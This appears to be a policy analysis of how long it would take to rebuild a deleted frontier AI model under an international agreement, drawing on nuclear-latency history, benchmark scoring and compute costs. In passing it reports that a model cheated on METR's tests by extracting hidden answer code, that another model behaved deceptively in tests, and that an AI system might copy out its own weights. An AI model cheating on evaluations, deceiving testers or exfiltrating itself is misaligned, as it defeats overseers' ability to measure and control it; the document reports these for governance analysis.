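In *The Abolition* (1984), the American writer Jonathan Schell argued that the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons could make abolishing them safer. The nuclear powers would destroy their weapons but keep an agreed ability to build new ones. A government tempted to cheat could expect only a brief advantage, because its rivals could rebuild too. Schell called this weaponless deterrence. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, a chapter of a 2024 book by Fuhrmann, uses the same term for the benefits that latent states seek today.

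In 1995 the analyst Michael Mazarr developed a related proposal for "virtual nuclear arsenals". Governments would take their weapons apart and store the pieces separately under inspection. No state would have a bomb ready to use, but each could put its weapons back together. States would give up much less than South Africa did, and the time they needed to rearm would depend on how far apart the pieces were and how much work reassembly took.

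In *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons* (2008), George Perkovich and James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment recognised that nuclear-armed states might refuse to disarm unless they could keep some capacity to rebuild, as insurance against cheating by others. But a government that wanted to cheat could use the laboratories and staff it had kept, and countries that had never had the bomb would object to a new privilege for those that had. These problems make retained capability easier to defend as a temporary aid to disarmament than as a permanent arrangement.

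Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, was more pessimistic. An economist and one of the main theorists of nuclear deterrence, he had argued since the 1970s that we should ask how many weapons, and of what size, a government could produce by what date, rather than whether it "has the bomb". Switzerland, he wrote, did not really have an army but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. The United States needed about five years to build its first two nuclear weapons, but he thought India, which has already made them, might need a few weeks or less to make them again.

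If every former nuclear power could rebuild this quickly, Schelling expected each of them to have plans for doing so. Each would also suspect the others of hiding material, since enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezer compartment of his refrigerator. When war seemed likely, no government could safely wait to see whether its rivals had started rebuilding, so all of them would race. The winner would have good reason to attack the others' laboratories before they finished, or to demand their surrender. Schelling concluded that "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis", and preferred the existing balance, in which the major powers had learned to protect their weapons from surprise attack.

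He made a related objection to storing warheads away from their missiles, and the objection also applies to Mazarr's proposal. An enemy can disable a weapon kept in pieces by destroying the missile, the warhead or the means of bringing them together. Storing warheads in a few central places makes this easier, and inspections reveal where those places are. A state that fears losing its weapons has a reason to reassemble them early.

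Alex Bollfrass replied in *Freezer Burn, Part II* (2009) that Schelling's case depends on the bomb being irresistible in a major crisis. Schelling's own essay gives some reason to doubt that it is, since he counts about eight wars since 1945 in which one side had nuclear weapons and nobody used them. But in most of those wars the nuclear power was in no danger of being destroyed and its opponent was not building a bomb, so they are weak evidence about what two great powers would do if each thought the other was about to finish a bomb first.

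Schell and Schelling disagree less about the facts than they seem to. Schell's proposal depends on states rebuilding fast enough that a cheater can expect a response, but the same speed produces the race to rearm that Schelling describes. If every state needed two years to rebuild, a crisis lasting a few weeks would usually end before anyone had a bomb, but a state that had secretly started 18 months earlier would be almost unopposed. Schelling mentions one way to slow the race, a "rearmament agreement" under which all sides would rebuild small arsenals under inspection, though he says only that it might work.

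### Warning time in the 1946 plan

The first detailed plan for international control of nuclear weapons relied on an estimate of rebuilding time. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) advised the US government to give up its monopoly on the bomb in stages. Historians usually call it the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, who led the committee that commissioned it, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the group that wrote it. Under the plan, a new international body, the Atomic Development Authority, would own the world's uranium mines, enrichment plants and large reactors. National governments would keep safer work, such as research with small reactors.

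Barnard and colleagues began by looking for a system of inspection but decided that inspection alone would not be enough. If governments could run their own uranium mines for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to work out what each mine was really for. The plan would make any uranium mine or enrichment plant outside the Authority's control illegal, whatever its purpose. Barnard and colleagues thought the mere existence of such a plant would then be a "danger signal".

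A government could still seize the Authority's plants on its own territory. Barnard and colleagues did not expect guards to stop it, and thought a United Nations force could be little more than a token. They proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles among several countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, its rivals would have similar ones on theirs. They estimated that the government would need "a year or more" after the seizure to make enough bombs to have an important influence on a war. The seizure would be obvious at once, so other countries would have nearly all of that year to respond.

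The estimate depended on the condition of what the government seized. The plan called for small stockpiles, plants designed to be hard to misuse, and denaturing, which meant mixing uranium-235 or plutonium with other isotopes to make it less useful for bombs. After the report's publication, a group of leading scientists, including Oppenheimer, explained the limits of denaturing in a statement released by the State Department (1946). Separating the isotopes again would require a special plant. Building one and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years. If a plant already existed, significant production could begin within months. The scientists therefore thought it unwise to count on even a year without reasonable assurance that nobody had a hidden plant.

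The plan was weakest during the transition. Until the Authority had built plants elsewhere, the existing ones would remain in the United States. Barnard and colleagues told American readers that if the plan broke down during this period, the country would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". This advantage gave the Soviet Union reason for concern. It rejected the version the United States presented to the United Nations in June 1946 and demanded that the Americans destroy their bombs before any system of control was in place.

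The authors also distinguished what the United States knew from the plants it owned. Theoretical knowledge could save a rival time by ruling out unworkable designs and letting it work on several stages at once. The authors could not say how much time, but thought it might be a year or so, or almost nothing. Practical experience was harder to pass on, and even a rival with all the theory would need many years to produce a bomb.

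### Equal times and short times

The 1946 plan shows why the two sides' rebuilding times should be close as well as long. Suppose one party starts to rebuild in secret, and its rival starts as soon as it finds out. Then

cheater's lead = time to detect + rival's rebuilding time − cheater's rebuilding time

If both sides need nine months to rebuild and detection takes three, the cheater is ahead for three months. If the rival has also given up its chips and needs fifteen months, the lead grows to nine. This is why Barnard and colleagues wanted nuclear plants in several countries. Two AI developers that delete equally capable models may have made very unequal sacrifices if one keeps far more chips.

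Equal rebuilding times are not enough if they are short. If both parties need only two months to rebuild and detection still takes three, the lead is again three months, but the cheater finishes before anyone notices. It could then use its lead to stop the rival from catching up, which is the danger Schelling described. Rebuilding times therefore need to be long enough to give others a chance to stop the first rebuild, and equal to limit what the cheater gains if others fail to stop it.

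The parties will also disagree about how short a time is acceptable. A government giving up its best model would feel safer if it kept the chips and staff to rebuild within weeks, and keeping them might persuade it to sign, but its rival would see them as a threat. Japan already has this problem with China, although it has never built a bomb. In a paper on Japan's plutonium, the Carnegie Endowment considered it highly unlikely that Japan would make weapons from it, but still expected a larger stock to worsen tensions with its neighbours. Montgomery and Yoshihara (2026), in *Tokyo's Nuclear Dilemma*, report deep suspicion in China about Japan's intentions. They warn that if Japan tried to build a bomb, its adversaries would have time to attack before it had one, or before it had an arsenal that could survive a first strike.

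Promises do little to settle such suspicions. Japan has long had a policy of not possessing or producing nuclear weapons or allowing them into the country. According to Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026), Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said in October 2026 that her government still upheld this policy, but she left room to change how Japan's security documents describe it. Because a government can reword a policy quickly, a cautious rival will pay more attention to Japan's plutonium than to its stated policy.

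Fuhrmann's statistics and case studies in *Influence Without Arms* show that nuclear latency helps states deter attacks and gives them more influence, but also provokes conflict. An AI agreement would therefore have to settle how much capacity to rebuild each side may keep as insurance. If one side decides this alone, the other has a reason to shorten its own rebuilding time.

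## Defining the capability given up and when it counts as regained

Before two governments can negotiate over how much rebuilding capacity each may keep, they have to agree on what counts as a rebuild. Without that agreement, estimates of how long it would take to rebuild an AI capability can differ as widely as estimates of how long Japan would need to build a nuclear bomb. The estimates depend on what the rebuilt system must do, whether it has to match the old model or the current frontier, when timing starts, and who is rebuilding.

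### The finish line

The most obvious criterion for counting a capability as regained is a matching score on general tests. If the deleted model scored 80 percent on an agreed set of problems, the rebuild is complete when another system scores 80 percent. This suits an agreement about a general-purpose model because the parties don't have to list every use they fear. But if only one of the model's abilities worries them, this criterion may be met too late, because a rebuilder could regain that ability before matching the overall score.

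An agreement could instead count the capability as regained once a model can perform one dangerous task. OpenAI's safety rules already contain such a threshold. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at its "critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning it can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. A treaty would need more exact wording, since the parties would have to agree on which systems are well protected and how often the model must succeed. Finke considers capability limits like this one but prefers limits that are easier to verify, partly because nobody has yet defined capability levels that would withstand deliberate attempts to get around them.

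The strictest definition of regaining a capability requires the rebuilder to use the model on the same scale as before. How much time this adds depends on how the rebuilder got the model. A developer that has just trained a frontier model on 10,000 chips, the low end of Barnett's estimate, can run a thousand copies on the same chips if each copy needs ten. A group that stole the weights but owns only a few dozen chips could pass a test of ability at once but then need months to get enough chips to use the model widely.

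### Astra's two scores

Even a numerical threshold for counting a capability as regained can be very uncertain. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games on a 64×64 grid, designed to test how well an AI system learns unfamiliar tasks. The system gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying moves. *Schema* (2026), a paper on a method for playing the games, reports 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for the organisers' evaluations, and 55 private ones for competitions.

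Systems score more for finishing levels in fewer moves. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the organisers divide a human baseline move count by the system's move count on each level and square the result. A system that takes twice as many moves as the baseline therefore gets 25 percent for that level.

In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 percent on the semi-private games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The main difference was the harness, the software that presents the game to the model and carries out its moves. The standard harness is the same for every developer's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The other uses features OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

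The two top scores also came from different settings for how much the model reasons. At the medium setting, Astra scored 38.6 percent with the standard harness and 98.4 percent with the other. If an agreement set the threshold for regaining the capability at 60 percent without specifying a harness, the same model at the same setting could score well below it or far above it. A spending limit could also matter. Astra's best run with the standard harness cost about $26,000, while the 99.9 percent run cost about $19,000.

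OpenAI had already reported a similar effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Sol's scores tripled when OpenAI retained its reasoning and condensed its conversations. Comparisons between models can also mix harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own coverage compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent. Sol had used the standard harness, so its score should be compared with Astra's 62.7 percent.

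ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score because the standard harness shows how models compare under equal conditions, while the developer's harness shows what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it. An estimate of reconstitution time should assume the rebuilder has its best tools, because it would use them. Scher and colleagues warn that a new way of prompting could make an old model perform much better on a critical test. A developer that has kept a weaker model might therefore regain the capability by improving the harness, without any training run for inspectors to detect.

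The parties would also have to record the old model's scores before deletion, since nobody could run it afterwards. They should avoid tests on which it came close to the maximum. With OpenAI's harness, Astra scored 96.7 percent even with its reasoning setting at "none", so a much weaker model might also score close to 100 percent.

### Sol's three time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had a different problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, because the model's score depended on the scoring rules. METR measures a model's 50 percent time horizon, which eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains as the time a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a ten-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a human ten hours, though it may not take ten hours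 itself.

Sol often cheated, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave details of the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
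| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the longest tasks, which helps explain the very wide interval in the middle row. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

The choice would affect an estimate of reconstitution time because analysts often judge the work needed for a rebuild from comparable models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below its Claude Mythos. If OpenAI deleted Sol, an analyst using that figure could take Opus 4.6 as a guide to what a replacement would need. An analyst using 270 hours would be relying on a figure far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

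METR's usual rule makes sense for measuring honest work but is less suitable for an agreement about cyberattacks, because a model that breaks into a hidden test has shown some of the skill the parties are worried about. METR also believes that prompts and task wording affect how often a model cheats, so two careful inspectors could get different results from the same model.

### The old model or the current frontier

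A developer rebuilding a capability could aim to match either the model it gave up or the current frontier. Suppose a developer had deleted a model as good as GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. By September, it would have needed to score 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness to match the deleted model, and 62.7 percent to match the frontier.

The right target depends on the danger. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon remains dangerous even when better models exist, so the target should stay fixed. Military advantage is relative, so the target in an agreement meant to preserve a balance between rivals would have to rise as the best models improve. Cybersecurity is harder to classify. Defenders can use newer models to find and repair flaws, so a system that could break into well-protected networks in 2026 might fail against those of 2028.

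The two targets are the same if everyone stops at once and nobody improves on the models that remain. That is unlikely if only training compute is limited, because, as Finke notes, algorithmic progress would continue.

### When the clock starts

Because outsiders usually cannot see the decision to rebuild, an agreement may need to measure reconstitution time from the first forbidden act. The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. It would also ban unmonitored clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents, meaning AI chips with more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s.

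Sixteen H100s would need two years at their full theoretical speed to perform 10²⁴ operations. Anyone trying to rebuild quickly and in secret would therefore have to assemble an illegal cluster long before the training run passed the limit. But they could plan the run, collect data and recruit staff before breaking either rule. If a nine-month rebuild begins with three months of such preparation, only six months pass between the first forbidden act and the end of the rebuild.

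A state could also announce that it is leaving the agreement. Finke recommends four months' notice, which is shorter than most of the notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements. Scher and colleagues propose twelve months, during which the departing state would have to give up its large chip clusters or permanently disable them. A state that complied would have to replace its chips before it could rebuild. If it instead kept them and did the three months of preparation during a four-month notice period, it could finish rebuilding six months after leaving, which is ten months after giving notice.

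The decision to rebuild is still the best starting point for an estimate, because time counted from that point covers all the work. Analysts can then separately estimate when the first forbidden act would probably occur, to show how much of the rebuild would be finished before inspectors had anything to find.

### Who is rebuilding

A former holder that rebuilds openly can use all its data centres and staff and keep buying from its suppliers. It will probably be the fastest rebuilder, but other governments will know what it is doing. If it rebuilds in secret, it has to use chips that inspectors have not found or disguise its work on chips they monitor, and it has to keep its staff quiet. Secrecy will probably make training take longer, but others may lose much more time than that by noticing late.

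A rival that never had the model cannot strictly regain it, but the time it needs to reach the same capability still matters. If it was only slightly behind, it may need little time even though it has none of the former holder's records. A state outside the agreement may have to start by building a data centre. Finke cites twelve months as the fastest planned time to build a frontier facility using a gigawatt of power, and four months as the fastest construction so far.

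Scher and colleagues name non-member countries and secret state-backed projects within member countries as two threats to their agreement. Governments would need a separate estimate of reconstitution time for each, since a measure that slows one may not slow the other. For example, removing a company's known data centres would not delay a foreign state that is building its own.

### What may survive

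Companies often retire a model without deleting it. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of those it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full retirement process, in January 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic stopped offering it as before but could bring it back without retraining it.

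This promise would conflict with an agreement to delete a dangerous model. *On model weight preservation*, an online discussion of Anthropic's policy, raises the objection that keeping such a model could be reckless because someone might steal the weights, or an AI system might copy them out. It also suggests that companies could store the weights offline in isolation, as laboratories store smallpox. That might reduce the risk of theft, but the owner could still restore the model quickly.

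Deleting the final weights may also leave most of the work intact. OpenAI cancelled the release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it behaved more deceptively in tests than earlier models. But Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will use the same base model for future versions of GPT-6. A base model is the product of pretraining, so a developer that keeps it only has to repeat the post-training. A developer may also have several finished versions of a model. OpenAI, for example, gave METR access to both the final checkpoint of Sol and a "railfree" version. An agreement that named only one version would leave the others available.

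The table shows which parts of a rebuild each surviving item would shorten.

| What survives | What it shortens |
|---|---|
| Copies of the final weights | The whole rebuild, apart from loading and testing the model |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Pretraining, and some post-training if the developer saved them late enough |
| Data | Collecting and filtering text, and preparing tasks and example answers for post-training |
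| Code | Setting up the training software and making thousands of chips work together |
| Experiment logs | Planning, choosing settings and running small trials |
| Stored outputs | Post-training, where they can serve as examples |
| Chips and data centres | Buying and building before training, and the training itself |
| Staff | Every stage, especially planning and repairing failed runs |

Analysts cannot simply add up these savings. If a base model survives, for example, keeping the old pretraining data saves little more time because the developer does not need to repeat pretraining. Deleting the data would then add little delay unless the developer also deleted the base model.

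Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers and that a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to frontier development. They cite David Luan, who led an Amazon research laboratory and said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget.

### A specification for the estimate

The simplest case to estimate is a leading developer that deletes its best model and keeps everything else. The test for whether it has regained the capability should be general because the developer is giving up a general model, although it might regain a particular dangerous ability sooner. The specification assumes the deletion is complete and leaves the chance of a hidden copy for a later adjustment. The developer need not use the new model as widely as the old one, since a developer with enough chips to train the model could also run many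 copies.

| Choice | Specification |
|---|---|
| Capability | The general ability of a leading developer's best model in October 2026 |
| Finish | A system matches the deleted model's best recorded scores on private tests of software work, research and unfamiliar problems, excluding tests on which the old model came close to the maximum |
| Test conditions | The rebuilder may use any harness within a fixed spending limit; cheating counts as failure, but inspectors report it separately |
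| Target | The deleted model, even if the frontier has moved |
| Start | The decision to rebuild, made immediately after deletion; a second estimate assumes a decision two years later |
| Rebuilder | The former holder, acting openly with its own chips; a second case has it acting secretly with fewer chips |
| Deleted | The final weights, base model and all checkpoints, along with any of the developer's other models that are stronger than the best open-weight model |
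| Kept | Data, code, experiment logs, stored outputs, chips and staff |
| Result | The times by which the rebuilder has a 10 percent and a 50 percent chance of finishing |

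## Retraining: compute, time and money

A developer that has deleted its best model and every checkpoint has to train a new one from scratch. The length of the main training run is the easiest part of reconstitution time to calculate because, like Iran's breakout time, it is a workload divided by a rate.

### The formula

days of training = training compute / (number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × 86,400)

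Training compute is measured in FLOP, peak speed is measured in FLOP per second, and a day has 86,400 seconds. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips achieve in practice. They lose much of the rest waiting for data from memory or other chips.

The largest training run known to Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the computing power used in AI, produced Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI). Epoch AI estimates that it took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An Nvidia H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. With 100,000 H100s at 40 percent utilisation, the run would take

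5 × 10²⁶ / (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400) ≈ 145 days

A million chips would finish in 14.5 days, and 10,000 would need about four years.

Grok 4 may no longer hold the record, since most leading developers do not publish their training compute. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI sometimes estimates the compute from the model's test scores. But a good model may need much less compute than the record. In December 2026, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), an online forum post, relayed a statement by Anthropic that its frontier models had mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including post-training. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic was describing most of its 2026 models, so the largest ones could have used more.

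| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Run of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 14.5 days | 2.9 days |
| 100,000 | 145 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 4 years | 289 days |

A developer's best model is more likely to be an exception than its other models are, so the middle column is probably the better guide to the case specified earlier. But a government that relies on that column could overestimate its warning time by a factor of five. The parties could remove most of this uncertainty by having inspectors read the training compute from the developer's logs before the developer deletes the model.

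The assumed utilisation of 40 percent may be too high. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35 percent for pretraining on the H800, a chip with the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and connections. At those rates, the 145-day run would take between 165 and 386 days. A developer can shorten the run by training with less precise numbers, which chips process faster. By Denain and Wu's figures, this raises the peak speed by about half, which would cut 145 days to about 96.

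Reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training that uses scored tasks, uses chips much less efficiently. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5 to 20 percent in their main text and 1 to 10 percent in their appendix. If reinforcement learning accounts for a fifth of the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and runs at 10 percent utilisation, it would take 116 days on 100,000 chips, as long as the other four-fifths. The total would rise from 145 days to 231. Adding chips also helps less at this stage, because the model has to finish a long task before the software can score it.

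### How many chips a developer has

A million chips is now a realistic number for a leading developer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five companies were using at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents. OpenAI was using about 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 615,000. These estimates are quite uncertain, and OpenAI's could be anywhere from 1.25 to 2.19 million.

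No company could easily use all these chips for one training run, because they are spread across many sites and the company also needs them to serve its customers. In 2025, OpenAI used roughly half of its computing power for research and training and the other half to run its products. But the largest known data centre, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 700,000 H100-equivalents and could repeat a run the size of Grok 4's in three weeks. For OpenAI, 100,000 chips would be only 6 percent of the total, so a leading developer that keeps its chips would probably need between a few weeks and five months for the final run.

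That time gets shorter as companies add chips. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. After one more year of such growth, the same share of its chips would finish the 145-day run in 36 days. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter doubles every nine months.

Nobody would plan the four-year run on 10,000 chips, although the arithmetic is correct. Epoch AI estimates that training for more than about nine months makes little economic sense, because a developer could start later with better methods and chips and still finish sooner. It estimates that methods improve threefold a year and that chips provide 1.35 times as much computing per dollar each year, so a dollar of training becomes about four times as effective annually. If effectiveness grows steadily by a factor of *g* per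 year, a developer can finish sooner by waiting whenever a run started now would last longer than 1/ln *g* years. With *g* = 4.05, the limit is 8.6 months. A rebuilder that cannot buy new chips benefits only from better methods, so its limit is about 11 months.

A cluster of 10,000 H100s can do about 10²⁶ FLOP in nine to eleven months. That is a fifth of Grok 4's training compute, but according to Anthropic it would be enough to train most of the Claude models released in 2026. Whether 10,000 chips are a serious threat therefore depends on which model the developer gave up.

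### The work around the final run

The formula covers only the run that produces the finished model. Before that run, developers test ideas and settings in smaller runs, prepare data (some of it generated by other models), and train models they never release. Epoch AI says such experimental runs are often called "derisking runs" and excludes them from its estimates of a final run's cost.

Denain and Wu compared the cost of final training runs with each company's total spending on research and development compute. For OpenAI, they used an earlier Epoch AI estimate. For two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, they took total spending from documents the companies published before their January 2026 stock market listings, and calculated the cost of the final runs from the models' training compute.

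| Company and period | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

These shares are rough. MiniMax's falls to about 12 percent without its Hailuo video models, whose training compute is especially uncertain. The shares also measure spending rather than operations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, between runs or while engineers look for faults, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

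The final training run can shrink even as the whole development effort grows. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, but probably more for GPT-5's development as a whole. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and was projected to spend about $9 billion in 2025.

A developer rebuilding its own model can skip much of the experimental work because it already knows the results. Denain and Wu expected companies that follow the leaders to have a weaker version of this advantage. Followers can learn from publications, rumours and the outputs of other models, or from seeing that something is possible, so they should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the matter. A former holder should save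 more than a follower because it has the actual code, settings and logs, but this is an inference, and these figures do not measure the saving.

Repeating even a small amount of the research would be expensive. In 2024, OpenAI spent more than nine dollars on other computing for every dollar it spent on final training runs. At that ratio, a former holder that had to repeat a tenth of the other work would spend nearly twice as much on computing as one that repeated only the final runs.

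How many experiments a developer has to repeat when retraining a model depends partly on how closely it copies the old one. If it uses the same data, settings and type of chip, it needs few experiments. If it uses newer methods to save compute, or has to use different chips, it needs to test those changes before committing months of computing to them. The quickest plan may therefore be to copy most of the old design and adopt only the improvements that other developers have already shown to work.

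Experiments can run at the same time on separate chips, but the final run has to wait for their results. Some runs fail, although regular checkpoints let engineers restart from a recent point. After training, the new model has to pass the agreed test. A company would normally spend more time on safety tests before a release, but a government in a hurry could skip them.

These steps matter most to a rebuilder with many chips. If preparation and testing take two months and the final run takes 14.5 days on a million chips, doubling the number of chips saves only about a week out of two and a half months. With 10,000 chips, the same two months would hardly affect the total. The formula therefore gives a minimum, and it underestimates the total by the largest proportion for developers with the most chips.

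### If the developer gives up its chips

An agreement could require a developer to give up its chips as well as its model. By itself, this would have little effect on OpenAI and Anthropic, which own very few of the chips they use and instead rent from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. If OpenAI gave up its current contracts, it could rent the same chips or similar ones again unless the agreement also bound the cloud companies.

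There are many other chips to rent. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating worldwide at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped AI developers used less than half of them. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 alone could complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 48 days. Where cloud companies are free to rent out chips, a developer with enough money could replace its own about as fast as it could negotiate a contract.

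A state without access to rented chips has to obtain its own and build somewhere to put them. The best available guide to construction time is still Finke's two figures, about four months for the record and twelve for the fastest planned gigawatt site. Obtaining the chips adds to this. Installing them also takes time, though less than it used to. CoreWeave reported in May 2025 that it needed about three months between receiving hardware and earning money from it, and by late 2025 this had fallen to weeks.

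A smaller data centre may allow a faster rebuild than the largest one. At New Carlisle's ratio of chips to power, a one-gigawatt site would support about 640,000 H100-equivalents and finish the run in just over three weeks. Including twelve months of construction, the rebuild would take almost 13 months. A site for 100,000 chips needs about 160 megawatts. If builders could match the four-month record, this site would be ready eight months earlier, and a 145-day run would end less than nine months after construction began. The rebuilder might save more time by starting the run on the first chips installed, since Epoch AI thinks engineers can add more during a run.

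Four months is a record, and most builders would need longer. Finke also warns that construction times could fall, especially if an agreement restricts data centres small enough to build quickly. An estimate for a determined state should therefore give some weight to times below four months as well as to longer ones.

Chips may be harder to obtain than buildings. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. A Chinese developer that lost its chips would therefore have far fewer to draw on at home than an American one. If an agreement also controlled the supply of new chips, obtaining them could take much longer than construction, and past building records would be of little use in estimating the delay.

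### What a rebuild costs

At 40 percent utilisation, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 347 million chip-hours, whether the developer uses a million chips for two weeks or 100,000 for five months. A faster run therefore need not cost more if the developer can rent chips by the hour.

Denain and Wu assume rental prices of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, which gives a cost of about $520 million to $1.04 billion. Epoch AI reports that prices rose by about 30 percent in 2026, which would raise the cost to between $680 million and $1.35 billion. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost a fifth as much, or about $135 million to $270 million. If the developer also repeats a tenth of its earlier research, the cost of either run nearly doubles.

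A developer in a hurry might have to pay more. Anthropic's deal for the Colossus data centres costs up to $15 billion a year. If that paid only for Colossus 1, the price would be about $5.70 per chip-hour, and the final run would cost about $2 billion. The true price is lower because the deal also covers part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying well above the usual rate.

Building costs much more than renting. New Carlisle cost about $35 billion, or $50,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents would cost $5 billion, although its owner could use it for years after the rebuild.

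OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, so even at the higher rental prices, the final run would cost less than ten days of that spending. The expense would not delay a leading developer, but it would exclude many smaller ones, such as MiniMax, which spent $141 million in a year on all its research and development compute. The company most likely to rebuild a deleted model could therefore still afford to do so.

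### Capping the use of chips

Governments could try to lengthen reconstitution time by controlling what developers do with their chips. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and have governments approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller runs would need no permission. Owners could keep using monitored chips to run existing models, and could keep 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, without monitoring. The agreement would also restrict research into better training methods.

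Rebuilding a model like Grok 4 would take 500 times the permitted compute, so no developer could do it legally. Doing it in secret would probably add months or years.

The cap does much less to slow a government that breaks the agreement openly. Its data centres would still have the chips, connected and powered. A site with 100,000 H100s would pass the 10²⁴ limit after about seven hours of training, and if the government expelled the inspectors, the full run would take the same 145 days as before. The proposal requires a state that withdraws to give up its large clusters, but the state would have to comply just when it had decided it no longer wanted to be bound.

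Restricting the data connections between small groups of chips could slow such a government down. Scher and Thiergart (2024) discuss this measure in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Each group could still run a model, but the groups could not efficiently train one together unless the government rewired the data centre. Scher and Thiergart also warn that several sites with around 5,000 chips each might train a model jointly. Twenty such sites would have the 100,000 chips in the example.

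Scher and colleagues accept that the proposal would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, could expose secrets to inspectors, would create some openings for authoritarian abuse, and would hurt industry and financial markets. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, estimate that the biggest US technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, or about 2 percent of US GDP. Companies could still use the new chips to run existing models, but investors who expected better models would lose much of what they paid for.

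### Letting monitored compute grow

The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about the future of AI, proposes a different policy in its Plan A. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate all existing ones, and put both in data centres that each side can audit. The total number of chips could then keep growing. The reasoning is that governments can guard chips more easily than ideas, and that developers with more compute can choose safer methods even if they are less efficient.

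Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that if the agreement fails, a large stock of chips could make AI progress much faster and raise the risk of AI systems taking control. The stock would also shorten reconstitution time. The world's AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025. If a country's monitored chips tripled every year for three years, it would have 27 times as many, and a run that took 145 days at the start would take just over five days.

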